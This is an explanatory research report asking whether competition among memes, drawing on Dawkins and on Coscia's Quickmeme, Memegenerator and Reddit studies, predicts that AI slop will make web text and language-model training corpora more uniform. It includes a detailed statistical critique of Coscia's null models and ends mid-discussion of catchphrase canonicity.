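# AI slop as a population of memes: does competition among memes predict more uniform training data?

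## Memes, AI slop and the path from web page to training data

A meme is a unit of culture, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a captioned picture, that people copy with variation. Language models are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets them write. AI slop is low-effort model output that people publish in bulk. Developers train new models largely on text from the web, which now contains both human writing and the output of earlier models, so a phrasing common in one model's output can reach the next model. If such phrasings compete as memes do, a few might crowd out the rest and make later training data more uniform.

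The idea that memes compete in a measurable way owes much to the network scientist Michele Coscia. In *Memetics*, a blog post about his 2013 study of the site Quickmeme.com, he reported that memes both compete and collaborate, and that those with many partners tend to persist. In later work, he found that memes too similar to others do badly. Coscia studied jokes that people made, years before ChatGPT, and nobody appears to have published an application of his findings to AI slop, so the link is an inference. If memes suffer from resembling other memes, competition could just as well make a pool of text more varied as more uniform.

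### The meme before and after the internet

The word "meme" comes from *The Selfish Gene* (1976), in which the biologist Richard Dawkins wanted to show that evolution can work on any replicator, not just DNA. In *The Selfish Meme* (1999), an essay for Time, he described a replicator as a unit that is copied, with occasional errors, and has some influence over its chances of being copied. His examples from culture included tunes, fashions and ways of making pots.

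A gene competes with its alleles, the other versions of the gene that can occupy the same place on a chromosome. Memes have no such places. Dawkins argued that they compete for attention instead, because a brain can do only one or a few things at once, and newspapers and broadcasters have limited room. He also expected some memes to help one another last, and gave the example of an organised church, with its buildings, rituals, music and laws.

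In a note he added in 1989, Dawkins shows how a variant can take over without anyone preferring it. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but almost everyone now sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". Dawkins argues that the "s" and "k" of "sake" are easy to hear in a room full of singers, so a child who does not know the words hears the wrong version and joins in with it. This is selection, a systematic change in the shares of variants because some are more likely to be kept or copied. If both versions were equally easy to pick up, the wrong one could still take over in a village where the few people who taught the song happened to sing it. That would be drift, a random change in shares caused by finite sampling, with no variant favoured.

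Dawkins admitted that his argument was shaky on fidelity, or how accurately memes are copied. People alter and blend ideas when they pass them on, which seems quite unlike the all-or-none inheritance of genes. It is also unclear what counts as one meme. A symphony might be one, or each movement, or each phrase. Dawkins counted a phrase of Beethoven's as a meme if it was distinctive enough for a radio station to use on its own as a call sign. Anyone who wants to count memes in machine-written text has to make a similar choice between a word, a stock phrase, a sentence pattern and the outline of a whole article, and the result may depend on which unit they choose.

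The term "internet meme", which dates from 1993, is narrower and usually means a picture, video or phrase that users copy and rework as a joke. In Coscia's 2013 data, a meme is a picture template with a shared idea behind it, such as a penguin that does not know how to talk to girls, and each captioned use of the template is an implementation. Such memes leave dated records on a website, which makes them far easier to study than tunes in people's heads. Nautilus' *The Meme as Meme* quotes Dawkins as saying that people alter internet memes deliberately, whereas he had first imagined random mutation followed by selection. Machine text fits neither description very well. Its variation comes partly from the prompt, which a person writes, and partly from chance, because a model usually picks each next word at random from a weighted list.

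### AI slop and AI-generated text

People used "slop" as an insult online before language models could write a passable paragraph. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces its use on the anonymous forum 4chan to February 2010. Users there applied it to films and other culture that they found poor, lazily made and all alike, so the insult included a complaint about sameness from the start. People began applying it to AI images after the release of generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. The programmer Simon Willison helped popularize the newer sense in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (2024), using the example of a Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. Merriam-Webster chose "slop" as its word of the year for 2025. Its definition, reprinted in Fortune's *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says* (2025),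 mentions both low quality and production in quantity.

Willison noted that "not all promotional content is spam, and not all AI-generated content is slop." AI-generated text also includes work that somebody has checked, edited and cared about. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, think slop has no sharp boundary, but they offer three typical features: surface competence with little substance, far less effort than the same work would take without AI, and suitability for mass production.

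Readers do not agree on what counts as slop either. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, linguistics, philosophy and related fields what makes a text slop. Nine named irrelevance and seven named repetition. Three copy-editors then judged news articles and short answers to questions. Their agreement on whether a whole text was slop was close to chance. Cohen's kappa, which is zero when agreement is no better than chance, lay between −0.12 and 0.11 for each pair of editors. Kappa tends to be low when a label is uncommon, but a measure that corrects for this was only a little higher. The editors agreed much more about which passages were at fault. Some human writing also struck readers as slop.

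Software that detects AI-generated text does not distinguish slop from other AI-generated text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, but this includes text that a model revised as well as text that it wrote. A dentist's own page would count if she had a model tidy its grammar. Findings about AI-generated text therefore may not all apply to slop.

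### From a published page to a training corpus

In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Søren Riis (2026) describes the loop that connects one model to the next. A page like the Ottawa guide can illustrate this loop.

Someone asks a model for a list of sights, and the model writes one, a token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The wordings it gives the highest probability turn up most often. Then a person or company decides whether to publish the list, perhaps after editing it or discarding other versions. Search engines and social media feeds affect how many people see the page and whether anyone links to it or imitates it.

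Next, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, collects the page. Common Crawl, an organisation that gives away its archives of the web, gathered 2.2 billion pages in its November 2026 crawl. Much of any crawl comes from addresses the crawler has visited before. *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that 668 million of that crawl's 2.16 billion pages, a little under a third, were at new addresses. Old pages also stay in the archives, and a corpus builder can use them alongside the new ones.

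Raw web crawls are poor training material. Corpus builders usually extract the plain text from each page, filter out what they judge unsuitable and remove duplicates, according to *OpenWebMath* (2023). *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports discarding around half of all documents because they were not in English, 24 percent of the remainder for poor quality and 12 percent as duplicates. The remaining text is the training corpus, from which a language model learns. FineWeb, an open corpus of English text, contains 15 trillion tokens drawn from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024).

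Finally, a developer trains a new model on the corpus. Training raises the probability the model gives to the continuations in the corpus, and a wording that occurs often has more effect than one that occurs once. The new model then writes more travel guides.

Riis separates drift from selection in this loop. Drift comes from reusing text without any filter. Publication, ranking and checking act as selection, and their effect depends on what they favour, which could be quality or novelty as easily as blandness.

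Some phrases recur in the loop without replicating in Dawkins' sense. If one model writes the same opening line for a million travel guides, none of those lines is copied from another, and how well the line did with readers didn't affect how often it appeared. The line is copied from existing copies only when a person picks it up from a page or a later model trains on pages that contain it. The analogy with memes is strongest in those two cases and much weaker for the bulk output of any one model.

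### Measuring diversity

Homogenisation is a fall in the diversity of a body of text. The term is vague unless one specifies which feature has become less diverse.

Suppose that every travel guide on the web follows one of three templates, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pick one guide at random, and then another. The chance that both follow the first template is 0.6 × 0.6, and likewise for the other two, so the chance that the guides share a template is the sum of the squared shares:

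0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46

With three equally common templates, the sum would be 0.33, the lowest possible value for three templates. With a single template it would be 1, so a higher sum means less diversity. If the leading template grew to 0.8 and the others shrank to 0.15 and 0.05, the sum would rise to about 0.67. Rare templates can disappear with little effect on the sum, because a template with a share of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to it, so it is useful to count the surviving templates as well.

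Most text does not come sorted into templates, so researchers often use embeddings to compare texts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Researchers can score how similar the lists are for every pair of texts in a sample, then average the scores. A rising average suggests that the texts are growing closer in meaning, but it may only mean that more of them are about the same subject. An average can also hide structure, because a pool that has split into two tight clusters can score the same as one spread evenly.

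Text can become more uniform in vocabulary, syntax or meaning without becoming more uniform in the other two. A thousand guides to a thousand towns may share one sentence pattern even though their names and nouns all differ, and a thousand rewordings of one news report may have nearly the same meaning. Shaib and colleagues therefore draw on separate lines of research into repeated word sequences, repeated sequences of parts of speech, and variation in meaning. Slop could also widen the range of subjects on the web while making the style more uniform, if Kommers and colleagues are right that it supplies niche content for audiences too small to make human writing worthwhile.

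### Three claims

The prediction that competition among memes will make training data more uniform needs three things to be true.

The first claim is that units of machine text compete and collaborate as memes do. In Coscia's sense, two memes compete if they do better than expected in different weeks more often than they would if they were independent, and collaborate if they do so in the same weeks. Neither term implies intention. Testing the claim requires a null model, a randomised version of the data in which the memes are independent. It would count against the claim if stock phrases or article templates in machine text rose and fell together, or in opposition, no more often than in the null model, or if the pattern disappeared after accounting for the release dates of new language models. A new release can make many phrases more common and many others less common in the same week without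 any of them having displaced another.

The second claim is that these dynamics reduce diversity, but competition can also increase it. In the travel guide example, readers might tire of the most common template until the shares stood at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and the sum of squares would fall from 0.46 to about 0.35. This is negative frequency-dependent selection, which favours rare variants (the positive kind favours common ones). Evidence that diversity held steady or rose where competition was strong would count against the claim, as would showing that drift alone explains all of an observed fall in diversity. Finding that the web is becoming more uniform would not be enough to establish the claim, because a million people making similar requests to the same model would have that effect even without competition among phrasings.

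The third claim is that the reduction in variety reaches training corpora. Evidence against it would be a raw web that grows more uniform while the filtered corpora do not. That could happen if corpus builders removed most of the near-copies, or if their quality filters already rejected most of the repetitive pages. Filters might equally increase uniformity by keeping smooth, conventional prose and dropping odd or awkward writing.

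Evidence on these claims comes from several kinds of work. Studies of Reddit, Quickmeme and similar sites track real memes among real users, but the memes were made by humans and the results are mostly correlations. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions about copying and filtering, not whether those assumptions hold. Researchers who retrain language models on their own output can observe a loss of diversity directly, under conditions that they chose and that may be harsher than the web's. Transmission experiments, in which each person or model passes on a version of what the previous one produced, can show which variants a copier favours, though the chains are short and artificial. Measurements of the live web examine the actual text in question, but they rely on imperfect detectors and can seldom show why the text changed. On the third claim, the most direct evidence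 comes from what readers, ranking systems and corpus builders let through.

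## Image memes on one website: Coscia's 2013 study

Most early research on internet memes followed them through networks of people to learn which connections help them spread. Coscia (2013), in *Competition and Success in the Meme Pool*, left out the networks and asked whether a meme's popularity depends on that of other memes. His data covered about a year on a single website.

### The Quickmeme data

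Quickmeme let anyone choose a picture template, add a caption and share the result. In *The Reddit sleuths who brought down a meme empire*, the Daily Dot reporter Alfonso dates the site's launch to July 2010 and traces most of its traffic to the forum site Reddit. Visitors could rate a captioned picture without an account. A vote of "awesome" added 2 points to its rating, "average" added 1 and "bad" subtracted 1. The site also recorded which template each picture used, so Coscia did not have to decide which pictures belonged to the same meme.

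Coscia crawled Quickmeme in mid-October 2012 and kept the 499 memes with at least one implementation popular enough for the site to feature. For these he downloaded every implementation since 9 October 2011, which came to 178,801 captioned pictures over 53 weeks. Most had low ratings, and a few had very high ones. The sample leaves out memes that never produced a featured picture, including those that failed completely.

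Alfonso reports that Reddit banned Quickmeme in 2013, after three users gathered evidence that one of Quickmeme's founders had used automated votes to promote its links and had deleted a rival's links while working as a volunteer moderator. The founder denied it. Such manipulation would have favoured Quickmeme over other sites rather than one template over another, so it is probably a minor problem for a study of how Quickmeme's templates affected each other.

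### How Coscia compared two memes

Coscia first added up the ratings of each meme's implementations for each week. This gave every meme a list of 53 numbers, its weekly rating vector. The lists form a table with one row per meme and one column per week.

The raw lists are misleading. Sudden Clarity Clarence was usually much more popular than Courage Wolf, so Courage Wolf would seem to lose to it nearly every week even if neither affected the other. In busy weeks on the site, most memes gained ratings together, so unrelated memes would seem to help each other.

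To deal with both problems, Coscia borrowed a kind of null model that ecologists use to test whether species avoid each other's habitats, with memes in place of species and weeks in place of sites. He randomly redistributed all the rating points across the table 100 times, keeping each meme's total for the year and each week's total for the whole website fixed. The average of the 100 random tables gave an expected rating for every meme in every week.

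The expectation is roughly proportional, so a meme with 1 percent of the year's ratings should get about 1 percent of each week's. In a week with 500,000 points in total, that is 5,000. If the meme got 7,500, the ratio of observed to expected is 1.5. A week is good for a meme if this ratio is above 1 and bad if it is below 1. If a meme had no ratings and none in the random tables either, Coscia set the ratio to 1. He also treated any expectation below one point as one point, because dividing by a tiny number would have produced huge ratios.

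He then compared the memes in pairs. Two memes compete if, more often than usual, each has good weeks when the other has bad ones and bad weeks when the other has good ones. They collaborate if, more often than usual, each has good weeks when the other does and bad weeks when the other does. All other pairs count as independent.

Chemistry Cat, a cat that makes science puns, and Dwight, a pedantic television character, count as collaborators because each was more likely to do well in weeks when the other did. Chemistry Cat had a good week 20.75 percent of the time overall, but 60 percent of the time when Dwight did well and 11.63 percent when Dwight did badly. Dwight's results depended on Chemistry Cat's in much the same way.

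Coscia kept a label for two memes only if they had been on the site together for more than 25 weeks. As a last check, he ran the same comparison on 100 random tables, using the average of 50 in place of the observed ratings and the average of the other 50 as the expectation. He removed any pair that also seemed to compete or collaborate in the random data, which eliminated only ten pairs.

### Partners and organisms

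The 499 memes form 124,251 possible pairs. Coscia found that 38,619 of them (31.08 percent) collaborated and 18,744 (15.08 percent) competed. The average meme therefore had about 155 collaborators and 75 competitors. He was not surprised that collaboration was more common, since all the memes shared one site and visitors could easily like several of them.

Coscia suggests a few ways in which one meme could make another less popular. Someone with a joke may have to choose between two similar templates, or a new template may replace an old one. Users may also use one meme to attack another. Scumbag Reddit, a template for complaining about the habits of Reddit's users, had 298 competitors, and some of its captions mocked people who posted other memes. Coscia did not test which of these explanations applied to which pairs.

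Coscia also looked for groups of memes that all collaborate with each other, which he called organisms. The idea resembles Dawkins' example of the church. He used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every meme on its own and repeatedly joins the closest groups. In the strict version he chose, the distance between two groups is the distance between their least similar members. He stopped joining groups at a level he admits was arbitrary, which left 103 groups averaging 4.8 memes each.

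The 103 groups averaged 4.8 memes each, which accounts for roughly 499 memes, so every meme ended up in some group, even if it was the only member. In his later analysis Coscia counted a meme as part of an organism only if its group had at least three members, which was true of 336 memes. His own example of an organism, Chemistry Cat and Dwight, does not qualify because it is a group of two. Clustering finds groups even in random numbers, and the paper does not compare the 103 groups with groups from randomised tables, so they are weak evidence that memes form organisms.

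### Which memes succeeded

Coscia called a meme successful if people made more implementations of it during the year than the average of 358. By this definition, 177 memes, or 35.47 percent, succeeded. He then fitted a decision tree, an algorithm that repeatedly splits a sample by whichever feature best separates successes from failures. He gave it four features of each meme: its number of competitors, its number of collaborators, whether it belonged to an organism, and the height of its popularity peak, meaning its popularity in its best week divided by its weekly average.

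The height of a meme's peak mattered most to its success. Coscia called a peak high if the meme's ratings in its best week were more than 25 times its weekly average. Of the memes with a high peak, 13.41 percent succeeded, compared with 54.47 percent of the rest. If the average covers all 53 weeks, a meme with a high peak got more than 47 percent of its year's ratings in one week. On the same assumption, Ridiculously Photogenic Guy, with a ratio of 41.44, got about 78 percent of its ratings in its best week, while Futurama Fry, with a ratio of 2.36, got under 5 percent.

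The tree next divided the memes by their number of competitors. Among memes without a high peak, 75 percent of those with more than 77 competitors succeeded. The figure was 36 percent for memes with 50 to 77 competitors and 38 percent for those with fewer than 50. But among memes with a high peak, those with many competitors succeeded less often (6.25 percent) than those with few (17.3 percent).

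Memes with no high peak, many competitors and a place in an organism had the highest success rate in the tree, 80.3 percent. Coscia's poster, also titled *Competition and Success in the Meme Pool*, gives the percentage for every branch, and the number of memes can be worked out from these percentages and the group sizes in the paper. The 80.3 percent is 53 of 66 memes. Of the comparable memes outside organisms, 40 of 58 succeeded, or 69 percent. A gap that size would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Of the 58 outside organisms, 29 had more than 200 collaborators, and 23 of those succeeded (79 percent). Being in an organism therefore seems to have added little to having many collaborators. The claim that competitors hurt memes with a high peak also rests on small numbers, 3 successes among 48 memes against 18 among 104.

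Coscia fitted the tree to all 499 memes, then merged some of its branches to make it easier to read. He doesn't report testing it on memes left out of the fitting, so the percentages describe these memes and may not predict how other memes would do.

The finding about coexistence is thus fairly narrow. Among memes whose popularity did not come largely from one week, those with many competitors were about twice as likely as the rest to gather an above-average number of captions. This is a correlation between two things measured over the same year, and the paper mostly presents it that way. In his blog post, Coscia goes further and suggests that memes collaborate because that is how they survive. Some memes with many collaborators or competitors still had little success. Jackass Boyfriend had 306 collaborators but only 81 implementations, and Lazy Bachelor Bear had 280 competitors and 39 implementations.

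Coscia explains the reversal by arguing that a meme with a sudden peak stays in use only if it is not too similar to many others. This explanation uses competitors as a proxy for similar memes, but the study did not measure similarity. He measured it in later work and found that similarity reduces a meme's success.

### A label for almost any pair

The four inequalities look like a demanding test, but they nearly always amount to one very easy condition. Suppose that one meme has *a* good weeks out of 53, another has *b*, and they share *s* of them. Suppose also that every other week is a bad one, as in all the examples for which Coscia prints figures. The first condition for competition is that the first meme has good weeks more often when the second has a bad week:

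a / 53 < (a − s) / (53 − b)

Multiplying out gives 53a − ab < 53a − 53s, which simplifies to

s < ab / 53

The right-hand side is the number of good weeks the two memes would share on average if they were independent. The second condition is that the first meme has bad weeks more often when the second has a good one, or (53 − a) / 53 < (b − s) / b. This simplifies to the same inequality, as do both conditions with the memes swapped. Two memes therefore compete if they share fewer good weeks than independent memes would on average, and collaborate if they share more. The label depends only on the sign of the covariance between the two memes' series of good and bad weeks, not on its size.

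A pair counts as independent only if *s* exactly equals *ab*/53. Because 53 is prime and *a* and *b* are both smaller than 53, *ab*/53 is a whole number only if one of the memes has no good weeks. Otherwise, even two unrelated memes will get a label, much as a fair coin tossed 53 times can't land heads exactly half the time.

The paper's percentages are precise enough to recover the number of weeks behind three of its examples. The last column of this table gives the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test. This is the probability that the number of shared good weeks would be at least as far from the average as the observed number, in the same direction, if each meme's good weeks fell at random.

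| Pair | Good weeks of each | Shared | Average if independent | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry Cat and Dwight | 11 and 10 | 6 | 2.1 | Collaborate | 0.003 |
| Scumbag Reddit and First World Problems Cat | 14 and 6 | 1 | 1.6 | Compete | 0.49 |
| Scumbag Reddit and Hipster Barista | 14 and 21 | 2 | 5.5 | Compete | 0.02 |

Coscia cites the second pair as evidence that Scumbag Reddit makes the memes it mocks less successful. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated memes with the same numbers of good weeks would have at most one good week in common about half the time. The evidence is stronger for the third pair and strongest for the first.

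Even those results are less impressive given how many pairs Coscia examined. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) discuss the same problem in ecology in *Statistical challenges in null model analysis*, noting that 500 species form 124,750 pairs. A test at the 1 percent level would pick out about 1,248 of them even if all the species were independent. Coscia's 499 memes form almost as many pairs, and he applied no such threshold. Over a hundred of the pairs he labelled could be expected to look as striking as Chemistry Cat and Dwight by chance.

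The totals in the paper also suggest that Coscia labelled nearly every eligible pair. Each of the ten memes whose figures he lists has between 336 and 406 collaborators and competitors combined. If about 340 memes had been on the site long enough to pair with each other, they would form about 57,600 pairs, and Coscia labelled 57,363. The real overlaps were less uniform, since one of the ten memes had 406 partners. Still, the 25-week rule may have excluded most of the 54 percent of pairs without a label. If so, the study found hardly any independent memes because its method could rarely identify them.

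However, chance does not explain everything. If the memes were independent, collaboration should be no more common than competition, but it was twice as common. Something made many memes do well or badly in the same weeks, though they did not necessarily help each other.

### Trends, launch dates and front pages

One possible explanation is that memes go in and out of fashion. Fisher's test treats the 53 weeks as independent, but a meme that is popular this week will often be popular next week too. If two unrelated memes each have 10 good weeks scattered at random, they will share six or more of them about once in 700 cases. If each meme's good weeks instead form a single unbroken run, placed at random within the year, they will share six or more about one time in five. Gotelli and Ulrich warn that null models that ignore such dependence, called autocorrelation, detect patterns too often.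 They are writing about neighbouring places on a map, but the same reasoning applies to neighbouring weeks. Fixing the weekly totals accounts for the rise and fall of the whole site, but not of individual memes.

Launch dates create a second problem. Coscia made the random tables with an algorithm from the vegan package for the statistical software R. According to R Documentation's *Create an Object for Null Model Algorithms*, algorithms of this type keep the row and column totals but not the number of empty cells. The random tables can therefore give a meme ratings for weeks before anyone had invented it. The real table has zeros for those weeks, so they are counted as bad weeks for the meme.

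If two unrelated memes both appear in week 27 and each has 10 good weeks in the 27 that remain, they will share 10 × 10 / 27, or about 3.7, good weeks on average. But the percentages that Coscia prints are fractions of all 53 weeks, over which independent memes would share only 1.9 on average. The two memes would therefore count as collaborators about 97 percent of the time, just because they are the same age. A meme that faded early and one that arrived late could look like competitors for a similar reason. Stock phrases that arrive with the same language model would raise the same problem.

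The site's front page could have had a similar effect. If one picture gets there and collects a large share of a week's points, the week's total goes up, and so does the expected rating of every other meme. Memes whose ratings have not changed then fall below their expected ratings in the same week, which counts towards collaboration between them.

It is also unclear how well the weekly figures track attention. Coscia's published data file records the week each picture was made and its total rating at the time of the crawl, but not when people voted. If he built the weekly ratings from this file, a picture made in March would have all its points counted in the week it was made, even those from votes cast in June. The figures would then show how well each week's new pictures eventually did.

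The check on random tables could not have caught any of this, because it compares shuffled data with more shuffled data, and shuffling destroys trends, launch dates and front-page hits. The check also removed only ten pairs, which is odd. In data of this kind, a meme lands slightly above or below its expectation each week by luck, so by the arithmetic above, the check should have labelled and removed almost every pair. Coscia probably ran it somewhat differently from how the paper describes it.

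Gotelli and Ulrich describe the more usual procedure, which is to calculate the same score for the real data and for each of many random tables, then see how unusual the real score is. Coscia instead averaged his 100 random tables into one, which hides how much they varied. Even the usual procedure would be too lenient with this null model, because the model scatters rating points one by one, while a popular picture brings in thousands at once. A stricter null model could shift each meme's whole series forwards or backwards by a random number of weeks, which would preserve its runs of good weeks.

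### Whether partners help a meme last

The 25-week rule raises a more basic doubt about the link between coexistence and survival. A meme invented in May 2012 had been on the site for less than 25 weeks when Coscia collected his data, so it could not have any competitors or collaborators, however it behaved. It had also had less time to gather 358 captions. The study's design therefore creates some association between having competitors or collaborators and succeeding.

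But the rule is unlikely to explain the whole association. Memes with 50 to 77 competitors must also have been on the site for more than 25 weeks, while the group with fewer than 50 includes all the younger memes. If age were all that mattered, the middle group should have done clearly better. The counts behind the decision tree, combining memes with and without high peaks, give success rates of 24 percent for the middle group and 25 percent for memes with fewer than 50 competitors. The rate for memes with more than 77 competitors is 56 percent.

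This comparison is rough, because the group with few competitors includes both young memes with no partners and older ones such as College Freshman, which had 41 competitors, 308 collaborators and 974 implementations. The number of collaborators partly separates them. Among memes with no high peak and few competitors, 33 had more than 200 collaborators. All 33 had been around for a long time, and 16 succeeded. Of the other 37, which include the young memes, 10 succeeded. Age probably accounts for part of that difference. It explains much less of the gap between the memes with many competitors, of which 75 percent succeeded, and the middle group, of which 36 percent did, because both groups were old enough to have plenty of partners.

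Competition could have helped those memes, but there are simpler explanations. Quickmeme had been running for over a year when the data begin. A template that was already well established in 2011, and slowly lost ground as new ones appeared, would count as a competitor of many of the newcomers. It would also have had a full year to collect captions. Its many competitors would then be a result of its early popularity, not a cause of it. Comparing memes of the same age, and counting a meme's partners as a share of the memes it could have been paired with, would help to tell these explanations apart.

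"Success" here also differs from survival. Coscia takes a large number of implementations as a sign that a meme has stuck in people's minds, but a template could pass 358 implementations in a busy month and then disappear. Lazy Bachelor Bear was on the site for more than 25 weeks but counts as a failure because it had only 39 implementations.

### Competition and the variety of templates

The study does not measure the diversity of the meme pool or how it changed, so it contains no result about homogenisation. The number of competing pairs is not enough to determine how diversity changed either. Suppose a site has two templates, one with 70 percent of the captions and the other with 30 percent, and they swap shares every week. They compete as strongly as two memes can, but the sum of squared shares, the measure of concentration introduced earlier, is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 every week, so the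 site's diversity does not change.

Now suppose three templates have shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the two small ones grow together until the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The sum falls from 0.44 to 0.36, so diversity increases. If the two small templates shrink together instead, diversity decreases. The label would be the same in both cases, because the two templates move together in each.

The null model also hides the kind of competition that matters most for homogenisation. Coscia's method detects memes that trade places from week to week, but it can miss a meme that lost permanently. Gotelli and Ulrich describe a long dispute in ecology over fixing each species' total. Critics object that if competition has made a species rare, a null model that keeps it rare already includes the effect it is meant to detect. Likewise, if Chemistry Cat had driven another template almost out of use before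 October 2011, that template would have a low total for the year. Coscia's method would then predict that it does badly every week, so its poor results would look normal.

Coscia's data could be used to learn more about diversity than the study reports. The file gives the template and week of every picture, which is enough to calculate each template's share of new captions and track the sum of the squared shares through the year. This would cover only templates successful enough for Quickmeme to feature, and it would not show whether the captions on any one template were becoming more alike.

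## Reddit, Hacker News and Memegenerator: what similarity and imitation do to success

After his Quickmeme study, Coscia tested whether memes do worse when they resemble other memes, first with picture templates in 2014 and then with the wording of posts on two larger sites. If they do, competition should help keep a pool of memes varied. But people also imitate popular memes, and their imitations add to the pool whether or not anyone likes them.

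### Similar templates on Memegenerator

The 2014 study used templates from Memegenerator.net, a captioning site much like Quickmeme. As Coscia explains in *Average is Boring*, a blog post that shares the paper's title, he compared the templates in three ways. He compared their names letter by letter, which put the various penguin memes close together. He compared their pictures with SURF, a computer vision program that detects distinctive features in an image. He also reduced all the captions users had written for each template to a set of topics and looked for templates with the same topics. He then drew a network with a line between any two similar templates. The most widely used templates were near the edge of the network, away from the crowded middle.

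A template's name and picture don't change, so success can't have made them more distinctive, but its place in the network also depends on the templates that came after it. Lookalikes would pull a hit towards the middle, so either they made the original less popular, as Coscia's theory implies, or hits attracted few of them. The second explanation is plausible because the easiest way to imitate a popular template is to write another caption for it, which counts as another use of the template rather than as a rival. The most popular templates could therefore all look quite different from one another while most new pictures still used the same few of them.

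Unusual templates may also fail more often than they succeed, even if they account for most of the hits. Suppose that 800 templates sit in the middle of the network and 2 percent of them become hits, while 200 sit at the edge and 20 percent become hits. The edge then has 40 of the 56 hits, but four out of five templates there fail. Coscia dismisses "be different" as advice for would-be meme makers.

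### Repetition and fitting in

It is easier to isolate how repetition hurts success when people repost exactly the same thing. In *What's in a name?*, Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec (2013) studied 132,307 Reddit posts containing only 16,736 different pictures. Each picture appeared about eight times, often with a new title or in a different subreddit (one of Reddit's communities). On average, a picture scored lower with each repost. This effect faded if enough time had passed, and it depended on who had already seen the picture. After a success in a large subreddit, a picture was unlikely to do well in a small one.

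This is better evidence than the network of templates, because the quality of the picture stays the same. It also suggests that the penalty is limited, because it seems to depend on readers recognising what they have seen before. If two people find almost identical travel guides through a search engine, neither will know about the other's guide, so neither has a reason to mark theirs down for being similar.

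Lakkaraju and colleagues found that the best titles differed from earlier titles for the same picture but used the subreddit's vocabulary. They compare this with research showing that memorable quotations tend to put unusual words into familiar sentence structures. Readers may therefore penalise a near-copy but still reward writing that follows the conventions of its genre. Such voting could keep vocabulary varied while making syntax more uniform.

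Fan fiction provides some evidence that audiences reward similarity. *Sameness Attracts, Novelty Disturbs, but Outliers Flourish in Fanfiction Online* (Jing, DeDeo and Ahn, 2019) compared the popularity of over half a million stories with their novelty relative to other stories about the same fictional world. Popularity fell steadily as novelty rose, except that a few very unusual stories were extremely popular. The title of a later version, *Sameness Entices, but Novelty Enchants in Fanfiction Online*, suggests a result more favorable to novelty, so the finding of a steady decline may not hold. Fan fiction readers have also chosen to read more about characters they already know, whereas people scrolling through Reddit want something they haven't seen, so there is probably no general rule about whether audiences punish similarity.

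### The day after a front-page hit

On Reddit, a successful joke often sets off days of posts on the same theme, which seems to conflict with the theory that similarity hurts a meme's success. *Popularity Spikes Hurt the Future Implementations of Protomemes* (Coscia, 2017) therefore examines what happens to a catchphrase after it reaches the front page. It uses all 22,329,506 Reddit posts from between April 2012 and April 2013, and 1,194,436 posts from Hacker News, a link-sharing site with a more technical audience.

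In this study, a protomeme is a catchphrase that may or may not become a meme. Coscia looked for sets of two or more words that appeared together in post titles often and on most days, ignoring very common words such as "the". Depending on how strict the rules were, he found 2,731 to 5,585 protomemes on Reddit and 817 to 2,538 on Hacker News. The rules exclude a joke that appeared and vanished within a month, and probably admit many ordinary word pairs. This makes the protomemes quite like the stock phrases of machine text and rather unlike memes in the popular sense.

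The day after a phrase reached the front page, it appeared in 15 percent more posts than usual on Reddit and 8 percent more on Hacker News. The median score of posts containing it was about 10 percent lower on Reddit and 23 percent lower on Hacker News.

The figures for scores come from a statistical model that accounts for the phrase's usual score and its score the day before. On Reddit, the model's coefficient for a front-page appearance was about −0.1, which multiplies the expected median score by e^−0.1, or roughly 0.9, a drop of about 10 percent. Coscia could not see the front page, so he assumed that the 25 highest-scoring posts of each day were on it. When he assumed a longer front page, the drop shrank, to as little as 2 percent. He attributes this to including posts that never reached the front page, which is reasonable, but it means that 10 percent is the highest of his estimates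 for Reddit.

A phrase's score will often fall after a spike simply because the spike was lucky. This regression towards the mean would bring the phrase back to its usual score, but Coscia found that phrases fell below it. He also generated 50 sets of random scores that preserved each phrase's average and spread, and the front-page effect in these averaged zero.

The increase in use is less well established than the fall in scores. The estimate appears to come from a simple comparison between the days after a front-page appearance and all days. A phrase already in heavy use has more chances to reach the front page than a rare one, and it will probably still be in heavy use the next day. Similarly, if a celebrity's death is in the news, many people will post the name the next day without copying each other. Some of the 15 percent is surely imitation, but the comparison can't show how much.

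The lower scores may also have more than one cause. Readers may tire of the phrase, or the new posts may compete for the same readers. People who chase a trend may also write worse posts than people who used the phrase before it was popular. The repeated pictures make boredom more plausible, since their content did not get worse.

### Canonicity

On Reddit, the median score fell, but the score of the best post containing the phrase rose. This did not happen on Hacker News. Having more posts can raise the best score by chance, because the best of 115 posts tends to beat the best of 100 even if the posts are no better. Coscia thought luck was only part of the explanation, and that the successful posts used the phrase in unusual ways.

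To test this, he defined the canonicity of a post, which measures how closely it follows the usual wording of the catchphrase it contains. For every word in the title, he calculated the share of posts with that catchphrase that also contain the word. Canonicity is the average of these shares:

canonicity = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of words in the title and each p is the share for one word. Suppose the catchphrase is "grumpy cat" and a title reads "Grumpy cat Monday". Every post with the catchphrase contains "grumpy" and "cat", so those words score 1. If 30 in 100 such posts also contain "Monday", it scores 0.3, and the canonicity of the title is

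(1 + 1 + 0.3) / 3 ≈ 0.77

A title that contains only the catchphrase has a canonicity of 1. If "mortgage" replaced "Monday" and the share were 1 in 100, the canonicity would be 0.67.

Among posts made the day after their catchphrase reached the front page, high canonicity roughly halved the odds of being in the top 5 percent for the day. That would lower a 5 percent chance to about 2.6 percent. On Hacker News, canonicity had no detectable effect.

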